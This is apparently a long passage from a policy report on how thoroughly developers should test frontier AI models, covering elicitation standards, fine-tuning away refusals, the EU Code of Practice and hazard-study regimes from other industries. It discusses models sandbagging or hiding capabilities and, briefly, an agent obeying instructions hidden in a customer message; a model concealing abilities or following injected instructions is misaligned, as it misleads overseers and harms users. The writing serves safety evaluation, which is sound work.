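Help from stronger models is also a newer source of improvement. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote software to guide weaker ones through tests of reasoning about what other people believe. Across 72 runs, the weaker models made large and reliable gains, although the gains were smaller for models that were already good. So a developer's next release may make its previous one more capable, even if nobody alters the older model.

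Methods for uncovering hidden abilities also improve. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models and found that activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not work. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) described a version of steering that matched fine-tuning on eleven locked models but recovered nothing from models locked in a different way. A developer that had reasonably ruled out steering in 2025 would have had to reconsider it in 2026.

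### Four standards of sufficient effort

A developer could use any of four standards to decide how hard to try. Suppose it will add strong safeguards if a new model can complete 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Standard | What the testers do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Use the model as a customer would | 4 |
| Best published method | Remove refusals and use the strongest public tools and prompts | 31 |
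| Relevant malicious user | Match the skill, money and time of a capable criminal group | 44 |
| Relevant malicious user plus a margin | Add the improvement expected before the next test | 54 |

The same model is below the threshold by three standards and above it by the last.

Testing a model only as customers would ordinarily use it is too low a standard for deliberate misuse, because criminals will use it differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify, scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After further training by OpenAI, the model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. A developer that treated the zero as a measure of ability would have badly underestimated the model. Testing under ordinary use is a better guide to accidents, provided that the testers include the tools customers will connect to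 the model.

The best published method is a sensible legal minimum, since a developer ought to know about it. But it may be better than any method a lone amateur could use, and worse than what a well-funded group has developed in private.

If a developer must try as hard as the relevant malicious user would, the effort required depends on the danger. The AI Security Institute notes that such users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. What they can do also depends on how the model is released. An attacker who has downloaded a model can retrain it, but one who can reach it only through a website usually cannot. The developer has to say which attackers it has in mind, and a regulator can then dispute the choice.

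A margin covers what attackers will be able to do later. METR wanted testers to declare that their margin was large enough, and has METR outlined research that could help to size it, but there is no accepted figure. A simple estimate is

margin = expected gain per month × months until the developer can test again and act on the result.

If better tools add one task a month and the developer retests every quarter, the margin is three tasks. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download can never withdraw it, so the margin has to cover the years people will keep using it. At the same rate, three years would add 36 tasks. The ten-task margin in the table would suit a developer that retests every ten months, while one that retested quarterly would stay under the threshold, at 47. Regular retesting is therefore often a cheaper precaution than safeguards against abilities that may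 never appear.

For a hazard that could kill many people, reasonable practicability suggests that a developer should try as hard to elicit the capability as the relevant malicious user would, plus a margin, because the risk depends on that user's effort. Cost will rarely excuse a developer from doing this. In the worked example of a twenty-day search, the expected benefit was $8 million before any disproportion factor, and a few million dollars pays for a good deal of further training.

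### OpenAI's worst-case test

The study behind the gpt-oss result, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), is the fullest published attempt to match what a malicious user could do. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

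In biology, the model improved substantially, partly because it stopped refusing. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on every internal test but one, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the model performed about as well as o3 and, with web browsing, three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight competitor.

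The extra training achieved little in hacking. No version completed any of the simulated networks without hints, and none of the other elicitation methods added more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time. By extrapolation, the model would have needed 367 tries at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker might be able to make that many tries on copied code, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

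The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They are good evidence of what the attacker Wallace and colleagues described could do in August 2025. The study used simple software around the model and fairly small training sets, and Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. It also left no margin for later improvement, which matters more for a model that OpenAI cannot recall. The competing models did not get the same extra training, so the comparison probably understates their capabilities.

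### Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code

The most detailed official rule on elicitation is Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The Appendix's examples are fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adjusting computing power, rate limits, and supporting software and tools.

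It then sets two minimums. Testers must be able to elicit capabilities at least as well as the malicious users in the scenario being assessed. They must also test the model under conditions that match its expected use, including the tools and software that the developer plans or is considering for it. For example, if customers will run a model as a coding agent for days, the developer cannot test it only as a chatbot. If the developer knows that similar models already run inside other systems, and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model, it must take those systems into account too.

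The Appendix thus sets two standards, one based on the best available method and the other on the relevant malicious user, and the developer has to meet whichever is more demanding. A developer that expects only amateurs to misuse its model still has to use state-of-the-art techniques.

Appendix 3.2 does not mention a margin for later improvement, although other parts of the Code require developers to keep reassessing their models. It does not mention cost either, but one of the Code's recitals says that assessment should be proportionate to the risk, which is a looser limit than gross disproportion. The appendix also sets no minimum number of tokens, attempts or training runs, so two developers could follow it in good faith and test to very different depths.

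### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared eight developers' published accounts of their testing with Appendix 3.2. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it found no mention of elicitation methods. The other three disclosed different things:

- Anthropic reported flexible token limits for hacking tests, repeated attempts at virology questions, and tests of "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse, for chemical, biological and similar weapons.
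- OpenAI reported 12 attempts at each hacking exercise. It also used helpful-only versions, but did not specify in which tests.
- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts at hacking tasks and gave the number and length of its runs on AI research tasks.

In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself. It also included a helpful-only version in its influence-campaign tests of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows how often the model still refuses as an attacker makes more attempts to talk it out of refusing, which is more informative than a single score. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench results nearly three weeks after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Such mistakes are a good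 reason to publish a test's set-up along with the score.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, examined Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. In one test of RNA sequence design, the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The human experts had two to three hours, which the reviewers estimated gave them two to ten times the model's resources. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion overall, but asked the company to raise the model's limit, show how the score changed with more computing power, or justify the existing limit.

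That request is easy to defend as reasonably practicable. At $50 per million tokens, an attempt using 50 million tokens would cost $2,500. A developer could hardly call that grossly disproportionate when the hazard is a new biological weapon. The reviewers could make the point only because Anthropic had published the limit.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even thorough elicitation measures only what a model can do on a computer. Testing whether it helps a person do something dangerous in a laboratory requires a separate and much more expensive study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned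 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

In the trial, four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but chance could explain that gap too. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

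The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The participants were also not expert users of AI models. They had four hours of training with them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

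The participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. The first session was in June 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. No developer could run a trial like this before every release. Developers would do better to share the cost of regular trials and use them to check how well cheaper tests predict what people can really do. The Health and Safety at Work Act lets a designer rely on other people's research where that is reasonable, but it would not be reasonable to rely on a trial of mid-2025 models to clear a much stronger one.

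### Whether worst-case testing exaggerates the risk

Developers can fairly object that full elicitation measures a danger that hardly anyone could create. Few criminals have OpenAI's training methods, and the novices in the laboratory got much less out of the models than expected from the test scores. Extra training may also give a model a new capability instead of revealing one it already had. In the sandbagging game, concealment had lowered a model's score on one test by only 13 points, but one worked example raised it by about 35. A developer that treats every such score as a forecast will pay for safeguards that nobody needs, and may refuse legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers.

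The objection is right about forecasts, but elicitation is part of hazard identification. A developer can estimate the risk only from abilities it has found, and that later estimate can account for how few people have the skill and money to use an ability and for the safeguards in their way. Overestimating an ability is also easier to correct than underestimating it. The developer can relax an unnecessary safeguard within days, but it may learn of an underestimate only after someone has used the model to cause harm.

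A developer's elicitation effort should match that of the relevant malicious user, which excludes imaginary attackers with unlimited resources. Within that limit, the developer should publish the model's score in ordinary use beside its score after full elicitation. If the second score is much higher, safety depends on refusals, monitoring and how hard they are to get round, so the developer has to test those next. If the model still falls well short of the hazardous capability after full elicitation, even with a margin added to its score, the developer has a much stronger case for releasing it without special safeguards against that hazard.

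## How other industries set the depth of a hazard study

A developer can decide how hard to test for a capability it already has in mind by matching a likely attacker's effort. It still has to decide how many kinds of hazard to look for and how closely to examine each one. Chemical companies, drug makers, railways and car makers face the same decisions, and their regulators and standards bodies have settled them in four ways.

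| Way of fixing the depth | Main example | When the search is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement scaled to the danger | British major-hazard chemical sites | The effort suits the worst possible accident and the remaining risk |
| A prescribed method | HAZOP study of a plant design | The team has checked every part of the design against every relevant guide word |
| A fixed quota | ICH E1 guideline for long-term medicines | A set number of people have taken the medicine for a set time |
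| A stated stopping rule | EU method for railway changes | Every hazard left unanalysed carries a broadly acceptable risk |

### Judgement scaled to the danger

Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015, the operator of a large chemical site in Britain must show that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. *Joining up the dots* (Woodford-Phillips and Beedle, 2019) says the operator first has to understand what could go wrong. The regulations don't specify a number of hours or a method for this.

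Inspectors judge the depth of a hazard study. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for sites storing highly flammable liquids, written under an earlier version of the regulations, bases that judgement on the severity of the worst possible accident and the risk that remains with safeguards in place. So a complex chlorine factory near a town needs a deeper study than a simple chlorine store in a remote area, an example from *The Ongoing Challenge of Demonstrating ALARP in COMAH Safety Reports* (Ellis, 2003).

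HSE also ranks the methods for finding hazards. An operator with modest hazards may use an industry checklist or a review of past accidents. As the danger grows, inspectors look for methods such as HAZOP, which works from the plant's own design. They normally expect the operator of a novel plant to make some use of such methods, since a checklist covers only what has gone wrong elsewhere.

Ellis, a consultant, describes a study of a system for unloading liquid sulphur dioxide from road tankers, at a site a short distance from housing:

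1. The team worked through a diagram of prompts. "Vehicle impact" led it to ask whether a driver might pull away with the hose still attached and break it.
2. Because the escaping gas might kill people, the team modelled the cloud by computer in several kinds of weather. Doses with a 1% chance of being fatal reached several hundred metres, so it rated the accident catastrophic.
3. From known incidents elsewhere, it put the chance at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 a year. It divided this by ten to allow for locked gates and an emergency shutdown.
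4. At that level of risk, the company could refuse a further precaution only if it was impracticable or grossly disproportionate. An industry code listed five precautions against a tanker driving off, including wheel chocks. The site had none of them, so the team weighed the costs and benefits of adding them.

If the worst release had turned out trivial, the team could have stopped at the second step. For a higher risk, it might have needed a fault tree, which traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Specialists have to build these, and Ellis says most operators tried to avoid the expense. He also reports that HSE's later guidance pushed operators towards more calculation, so the depth that satisfied an inspector one year might not satisfy one a few years later.

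Under HSE's guide, a report fails if it overlooks a sequence of events that could lead to a major accident, but its analysis of each sequence need only be proportionate. A similar rule for AI would let a developer study a minor hazard briefly, but would still require it to list every foreseeable hazard.

Scaling effort to danger is the easiest of the four approaches to apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. A model that can operate software for millions of customers plainly warrants a longer search for hazards than one that only translates menus. But a developer cannot measure a model's capabilities in advance, whereas a chemical company knows how many tonnes its tank holds and can work out the worst accident before it begins a detailed study.

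HSE's treatment of safeguards offers a partial answer. Inspectors expect an operator to consider the release of a tank's entire contents, however good the valves and alarms are. Until tests justify a lower estimate, a developer could likewise assume that its new model is at least as dangerous as the most capable comparable model, and set the depth of its search accordingly.

Developers should not copy the guide's treatment of attackers, because deliberate misuse by strangers is one of the main reasons to search for hazards in a general-purpose model. HSE includes sabotage and rule-breaking among the causes an operator should consider, but gives terrorist activity and meteor strikes as examples of what inspectors may neglect.

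The written case also tends to be longer for a new technology. Rushton and Finch (2018), in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration*, explain that the shortest case claims only that established good practice covers the whole activity and that the company follows it. For the longest, the company has to find the gaps in that practice, explore further measures and justify each rejection. Frontier models have so little established practice that most developers would have to start near the longer end.

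### A prescribed method: the HAZOP study

HAZOP stands for hazard and operability study. The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a team of about five to eight people, including engineers, managers and plant operators. The chair is experienced in the method and independent of the company. When planning consent depends on the study, a senior official typically has to approve the chair.

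The team works from a detailed diagram of the plant's pipes and instruments. The designer explains what one pipe is for and how it should behave. The team then applies guide words to that intention, each suggesting a way the pipe could depart from it. For each departure, the team asks whether it could happen, whether it would matter, whether the operators would notice, and whether existing safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, the team doesn't try to solve the problem there, but the secretary records it and the name of the person who must deal with it. Once the team has used every relevant guide word, it highlights the pipe on the diagram and chooses the next.

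The table uses invented entries to show how a team might examine the hose and pipe that carry sulphur dioxide from the tanker to the storage tank in Ellis's example.

| Guide word | Departure | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing flows | Somebody left a valve closed | The delivery stops |
| More | Liquid flows too fast | Wrong pump setting | The tank overfills |
| Less | Too little liquid arrives | The hose leaks | Gas surrounds the driver |
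| Reverse | Liquid runs back from the tank | The hose breaks while the tank is under pressure | The tank empties through the broken end |
| As well as | Water enters with the liquid | Wet hose | Acid corrodes the pipe |
| Other than | A different chemical arrives | Wrong tanker | The chemicals react in the tank |

For "reverse", the team would find that the tank's pressure can push liquid back towards the break. This matters because the tank may hold more than the tanker did. The operators would notice the smell, but only after gas had begun to escape. The emergency shutdown that Ellis describes closes the tanker's outlet, so it would not by itself stop liquid coming from the tank. The team would record the problem and ask an engineer to consider an automatic valve on the tank side of the hose, which the industry code also recommends.

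The method has a clear end, because the diagram shows which pipes the team has finished. A finished diagram is evidence of coverage, but the quality of the search still depends on the team's members. Primatech, which sells services for such studies, warns that teams will probably miss important departures if they pick them by rote from a standard set. Suokas's 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, found that HAZOP searches are more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm, and gave this as one of the main reasons for omissions.

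A neural network has no equivalent of the pipe diagram, so its developer can't divide it into parts, state what each part is meant to do and check them one by one. But the developer can divide up the system around the model. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to refund customers after checking their orders. "More" would be an excessive refund, and "part of" would be a refund without the check. "As well as" would be also sending the customer somebody else's address, and "other than" would be obeying instructions hidden in the customer's message. In half an hour, a team could produce a list of tests for each action the agent can take.

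The team would then have to run the tests, because only an experiment will show whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction. A chemical engineer, by contrast, can often tell from the diagram whether liquid could flow backwards. So the guide words help a developer choose what to search for, but they don't much reduce the work of searching.

They also work badly for dangerous capabilities. A model that correctly explains how to grow a virus has not departed from its intended purpose of answering questions. For this kind of hazard, a developer would do better to start from the harm and work back to how a model could contribute. Woodford-Phillips and Beedle recommend the same order for identifying major accidents at chemical sites, starting from a loss of containment.

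Some safety engineers doubt that HAZOP is adequate even for modern industrial plants. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and similar tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete for systems full of computers. If she is right, an AI developer that only adapted HAZOP's guide words would have the same problem.

### How many hazards these studies miss

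Several researchers have compared the hazards that studies found with what later went wrong. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They then judged which contributing causes HAZOP and three other methods would have identified. Overall, the methods would have identified 55% of the causes. The share was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the plant's state were the hardest to identify.

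These are judgements about what a study would have found, so they depend on how generously the judges credited each method. But the result is not unusual. *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies done after incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports higher figures from earlier work by Suokas, in which HAZOP found 89% of the hazards it was designed to look for and 71% of those in accident reports. The gap suggests that some of the missed hazards lay outside the method's scope, so a more careful team using the same method might not have found them either.

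Caseley and colleagues also had a rare chance to compare two searches for the same hazards. Two contractors were competing to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. Both worked to the same requirements and safety standard, and used HAZOP, checklists and past experience. Independent auditors matched the contractors' lists of hazards halfway through the assessment and again at the end. They then estimated the total number of hazards by capture–recapture, which infers it from how many appear on both lists. The halfway figures given here exclude optional features that the project later dropped.

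| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards found by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Share found by each contractor | 49% to 67% | 85% to 87.5% |

The hazards that only one contractor listed included excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, neither of which is obscure. The shares may be too high, because hazards that are easy to find inflate the overlap. The lists also differed partly because the two designs differed.

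By the end, the two contractors had found 46 different hazards between them, about 98% of the estimated total, compared with about 86% for either alone. Each had spent roughly 350 hours on three early tasks related to finding hazards. At an assumed £100 an hour, a second team would have cost about £35,000 and found five or six more hazards. That cost would rarely be grossly disproportionate if any of those hazards could kill somebody.

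*Can Process Plant QRA Reduce Risk?* (Taylor, 2016) provides the longest record, following up risk analyses of 92 plants over 36 years. The plants had 26 major accidents, of which the analysts had failed to identify five or six (Taylor gives both figures), or about a fifth. Taylor considers four of these unpredictable with the knowledge of the time, but one of the four was a hydrogen explosion in a diesel tank, and an account of an earlier one was already in print. A court applying the rules on constructive knowledge might not have accepted that it was unpredictable. In another case, the analysts had left out operator and maintenance errors.

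Taylor's results are better than the Finnish ones partly because he counts whole accidents, while Suokas and Pyy counted every contributing cause. His analyses also included plant audits and lessons from past accidents, which he says ordinary commercial studies often lack. In most of the 26 cases, the analysts had predicted the accident and recommended a way to reduce the risk. Managers often delayed or never carried out the recommendation, or staff later undid it. More searching would not have prevented those accidents, so a developer has reason to spend some of its effort making sure that somebody acts on what the testers report.

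The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that conducts HAZOPs, gives a more favourable account. It says a team will find nearly all the major accident scenarios if it has a competent leader, expert members and up-to-date diagrams, and studies start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately. It blames most omissions on clients who would not agree to a study of start-up or similar operations. The consultancy has a commercial interest in this claim, but other evidence partly supports it. *The sprint project*, a report held by the Technical University of Denmark, lists "not enough time or budget" among 17 sources of gaps and errors in HAZOP studies.

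These figures exclude hazards that no team found and no accident has yet revealed. They come from industries with detailed designs and decades of accidents to learn from, so an AI developer has little reason to assume that one pass through a standard method will find more than half to nine-tenths of its model's hazards. The developer should at least know where the gaps are. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) wanted analysts to know exactly which types of hazard they had found and which they had not investigated. A developer could publish a list of the types it had not investigated with its test results.

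### A fixed quota

Regulators approving a medicine face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because nobody can predict all of a drug's side effects from its chemical structure. Regulators and drug companies agree common standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose 1994 E1 guideline covers medicines for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. Under the guideline, a company normally gives the medicine to about 1,500 people before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

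Most side effects first appear within a few months, so the six-month group should reveal the common ones and show whether they become more frequent. The group treated for a year is meant to reveal some of the later ones. If nobody in a group has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

| People treated | Highest plausible rate if no case appears | Chance of at least one case of a one-in-1,000 reaction |
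|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 78% |
| 600 for six months | 1 in 200 | 45% |
| 300 for six months | 1 in 100 | 26% |
| 100 for a year | 3 in 100 | 10% |

A company may also see a reaction without recognising it. Suppose 2% of untreated patients would have a heart attack within a year and the medicine raises that to 3%. Among 100 people taking it, the company would expect three heart attacks rather than two, and nobody could tell that the medicine had caused the extra one. ICH did not expect trials of this size to characterise reactions rarer than about one in 1,000. Doctors and companies have to look for those after the medicine goes on sale.

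A company needs more people than the quota, or longer trials, if animal tests or similar drugs suggest a late or rare harm, or if the medicine's benefit is small. It may need fewer people if the disease is rare. But it can't reduce the number just by saying it expects to find no harm. Its rivals must meet the quota too, so a careful company isn't at a disadvantage against one that would prefer to test on 50 people.

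The European Union's REACH regulation on chemicals requires more testing as the quantity of a substance that a company makes or imports increases. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply basic test results, such as whether it causes mutations in bacteria. At ten tonnes, the company normally adds a 28-day study of repeated doses in animals. At 100 tonnes, it normally needs a 90-day study, and at 1,000 tonnes a larger study of effects on reproduction. The company can omit a test for specified reasons, for example if the test is technically impossible.

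Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people will come into contact with a substance, but not to how poisonous it is. A company could make 900 kilograms of a potent poison each year without registering it. REACH partly makes up for this by requiring companies to get permission to use certain listed substances of very high concern, whatever the tonnage.

For an AI model, the nearest equivalents of tonnage are the number of users and the computing power used in training. A regulator can check both fairly easily, and more users mean more chances for accidents. But a single user might cause a catastrophe through misuse. A quota for AI would therefore need its own version of the REACH list, naming a few capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, that every frontier developer must test for however few users it has.

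A quota of test sessions would be easy to write and quick to meet, since a developer can run 1,500 conversations in minutes. But it is less clear what those sessions can establish. Patients in a trial respond to a medicine much as later patients will, and one patient's side effect does not spread to others. Users of a model, however, invent new uses and copy each other's successful attacks, so a quota is better suited to finding accidents in ordinary use.

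The year-long part of the ICH quota fits AI worst, because a developer may replace a model before the year is over. The maker of a generic tablet can rely on the original drug's trials if it shows that its tablet delivers the same drug to the bloodstream in the same amount and at the same speed. AI developers have no comparable measurement that would let them apply one model's results to its replacement, because two versions of a model can get the same scores on every existing test and still behave differently on an untested task.

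### A stated stopping rule

Quotas and prescribed methods end a search when somebody has done a certain amount of work. European railways end theirs when the hazards still unexamined are small enough. Regulation (EU) 402/2013 sets out the procedure for changes to a railway. Suppose a company wants to replace the signals beside its track with a display in the driver's cab:

1. The company decides whether the change is significant, considering how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily it can monitor and reverse it. The remaining steps apply only to significant changes.
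2. It lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard, such as a blank screen, a wrong speed limit or a reflection on the glass.
3. Experts estimate the risk from each. If one is so small that no further safety measure would be reasonable, they record it with their reasons and analyse it no further.
4. For every other hazard, the company shows that the risk is acceptable by following a recognised code, by comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly.
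5. An independent body assesses whether the company has followed the process properly and whether the results are suitable.

In the third step, the experts may set hazards aside only if the combined risk from those hazards does not exceed a defined share of the total risk. Forty hazards with a chance of one in a million a year each may look negligible separately, but together they amount to one in 25,000 a year.

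Under the regulation, the company also has to break a hazard down only far enough to see which safety measures will control it. For example, the display might show a wrong speed limit because of a software fault, old data or radio interference. If one independent braking system would protect the train in all three cases, the company need not break the hazard down further.

AI developers could adopt this rule about detail almost unchanged. A developer that blocks all technical help with nerve agents doesn't need to study separately what its model knows about each agent, as long as it tests whether the block works for all of them. The third step is riskier to borrow, because railway experts can check their estimates against a long record of accidents, whereas an AI expert who calls a new tendency broadly acceptable may have nothing to check that judgment against. The rule also only determines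 when to stop analysing hazards already on the list, and doesn't help estimate how many are missing.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, directly addresses hazards that the manufacturer has not identified. It covers automated functions that work as designed but are not good enough to be safe, such as a camera system that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer redesigns the vehicle to handle known hazardous situations, and searches for unknown ones until it has evidence that the risk they pose is acceptably low.

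A car manufacturer sets an acceptable rate of dangerous misjudgements and turns it into a target for testing. Suppose it will accept one in ten million kilometres. By the rule of three, it needs about 30 million test kilometres without one. A hundred test cars each driving 300 kilometres a day would take 1,000 days to cover that distance, so manufacturers also use simulation and seek out difficult conditions, such as low sun on a wet road. They continue to monitor the vehicles after sale.

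ISO 21448 is the closest of these regimes to what an AI developer needs, because models also cause harm without anything in them breaking. The developer would have to state beforehand what rate of unknown failures it will accept, and a regulator could dispute that figure before seeing the results. But the standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, and leaves out deliberate abuse and cyberattacks. A developer could set such a target for ordinary use, but would still need a separate rule for when to stop searching for possible attacks.

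### Using the four together

A regulator can combine these approaches. HSE's scale already includes HAZOP among the methods a more dangerous site may need. For a new AI agent, the danger that comparable models pose could determine the overall effort. Guide words could produce the list of failures to test for, and a quota of realistic sessions could set a minimum that no developer may argue down. A stopping rule could then determine when testing beyond that minimum may end.

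Once the industry had adopted the quota and the method, they would count as good practice under reasonable practicability, and a developer would need to weigh cost against benefit only for searching beyond them. This would remove much of the guesswork from that comparison, but only if the minimum was demanding. A low quota could do harm by helping a developer justify stopping too soon.

### Versions that change within weeks

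All these regimes work best when the system being studied stays the same. *The sprint project* describes a hazard evaluation as a "snapshot in time", and even a small change in design or operation can affect safety. Some of the accidents that Taylor followed up came from hazards that companies introduced after the analysis. The companies had procedures for reviewing changes but did not apply them consistently. Rushton and Finch advise operators to keep their safety reports up to date between submissions to the regulator.

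A chemical company can often limit its review to the part it has changed, because a new valve mainly affects the pipes and vessels connected to it. But further training can alter a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the training's purpose, so a developer that retested only what it meant to change could miss unintended effects.

Repeating the whole study for every version may be impossible. If a developer releases a version each month and a full study takes six weeks, the study will always be out of date. The developer could instead run a broad set of automated tests on every version, and start a new full study whenever it gives the model a new tool or a score for a dangerous capability rises by more than a set amount.

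A developer has to compare each new version with the last one that had a full study. If a rise of five percentage points triggers a new study and each monthly version gains two points, the third update would trigger one. Comparing each version only with the one before would never trigger a study, although the model would have gained 24 points after a year.

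## How much testing frontier developers are asked for and how much they do

The most specific official figure for how long testing a frontier model should take is 20 business days, from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. American state laws contain no such figure, and most of the outside testers whose access periods are public have had much less time.

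### What the Code adds to the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires any company that provides a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The company must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 does not specify the length of the testing, its budget or the number of tests.

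The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives some of this detail for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Signatories must consider four dangers for every model: loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer has to investigate these however few users it has, which makes them similar to the REACH list of very hazardous substances. It must also draw up its own list of other possible risks, using incident reports and what it knows about similar models.

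Under the Code, the developer first gathers existing knowledge about each risk from sources such as published research and interviews with experts. British courts expected much the same of the employers in *Dugmore* and *Allison*. The Code then requires the developer to run experiments on the model itself. The British courts did not decide in those cases whether employers had to run experiments of their own.

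### Open-ended testing

Under Measure 3.2, model evaluations must include open-ended testing, meant to reveal "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". For example, a tester might give an agent a week of ordinary office work and review everything it did, instead of scoring it on a fixed set of hacking exercises. This requirement comes closer than any other frontier AI rule discussed here to a duty to look for hazards nobody has imagined.

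But open-ended testing is part of analysing a risk that the developer has already identified, and its stated purpose is to understand that risk better. Testing for loss of control can still be broad, because that risk covers deception, power-seeking and self-replication. However, the developer could still miss a hazard unrelated to any risk on its list.

The Code also has no rule for when a signatory can stop this work. One signatory could explore for an afternoon and another for a month, and both could claim to have complied. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, would have to argue that an afternoon was not "appropriate" to the risk.

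### Twenty business days

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give their testers enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It offers "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point overstates this by describing the 20 days as a requirement. A shorter testing period is not automatically a breach, but a signatory should be able to explain why its case was unusual.

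Suppose a team wants to know whether a new agent can take over a company's computer network. It might spend the 20 days as follows:

- five days adapting its simulated network to the agent's tools
- three days fixing faults in the set-up
- five days running the attacks
- four days reading what the agent did
- three days repeating the attempts that failed for trivial reasons

With only eight days, the team would have to use a network it had already built and would have little time to find out why the agent failed.

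The appendix also suggests a relevant PhD or three years' experience as signs of a tester's expertise. It says testers need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. It gives no figure for either. A developer could therefore allow the full 20 days but limit each attempt to a few minutes, and the AI Security Institute's experiments with larger token budgets show how much ability that can hide. A regulator can easily check the number of days, but that number alone is a poor measure of search effort.

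Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to add a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation, improvements in the model's abilities after testing, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. So a developer whose earlier tests missed hazards should use a wider margin. The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

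With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent outsiders test the model as well as their own staff, and to give the outsiders adequate time, access and information too. The outsiders must not depend on the developer financially or for their management.

A signatory may go ahead without outside evaluators if it started looking for them early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none who were qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so it cannot assume that the evaluation would have found nothing.

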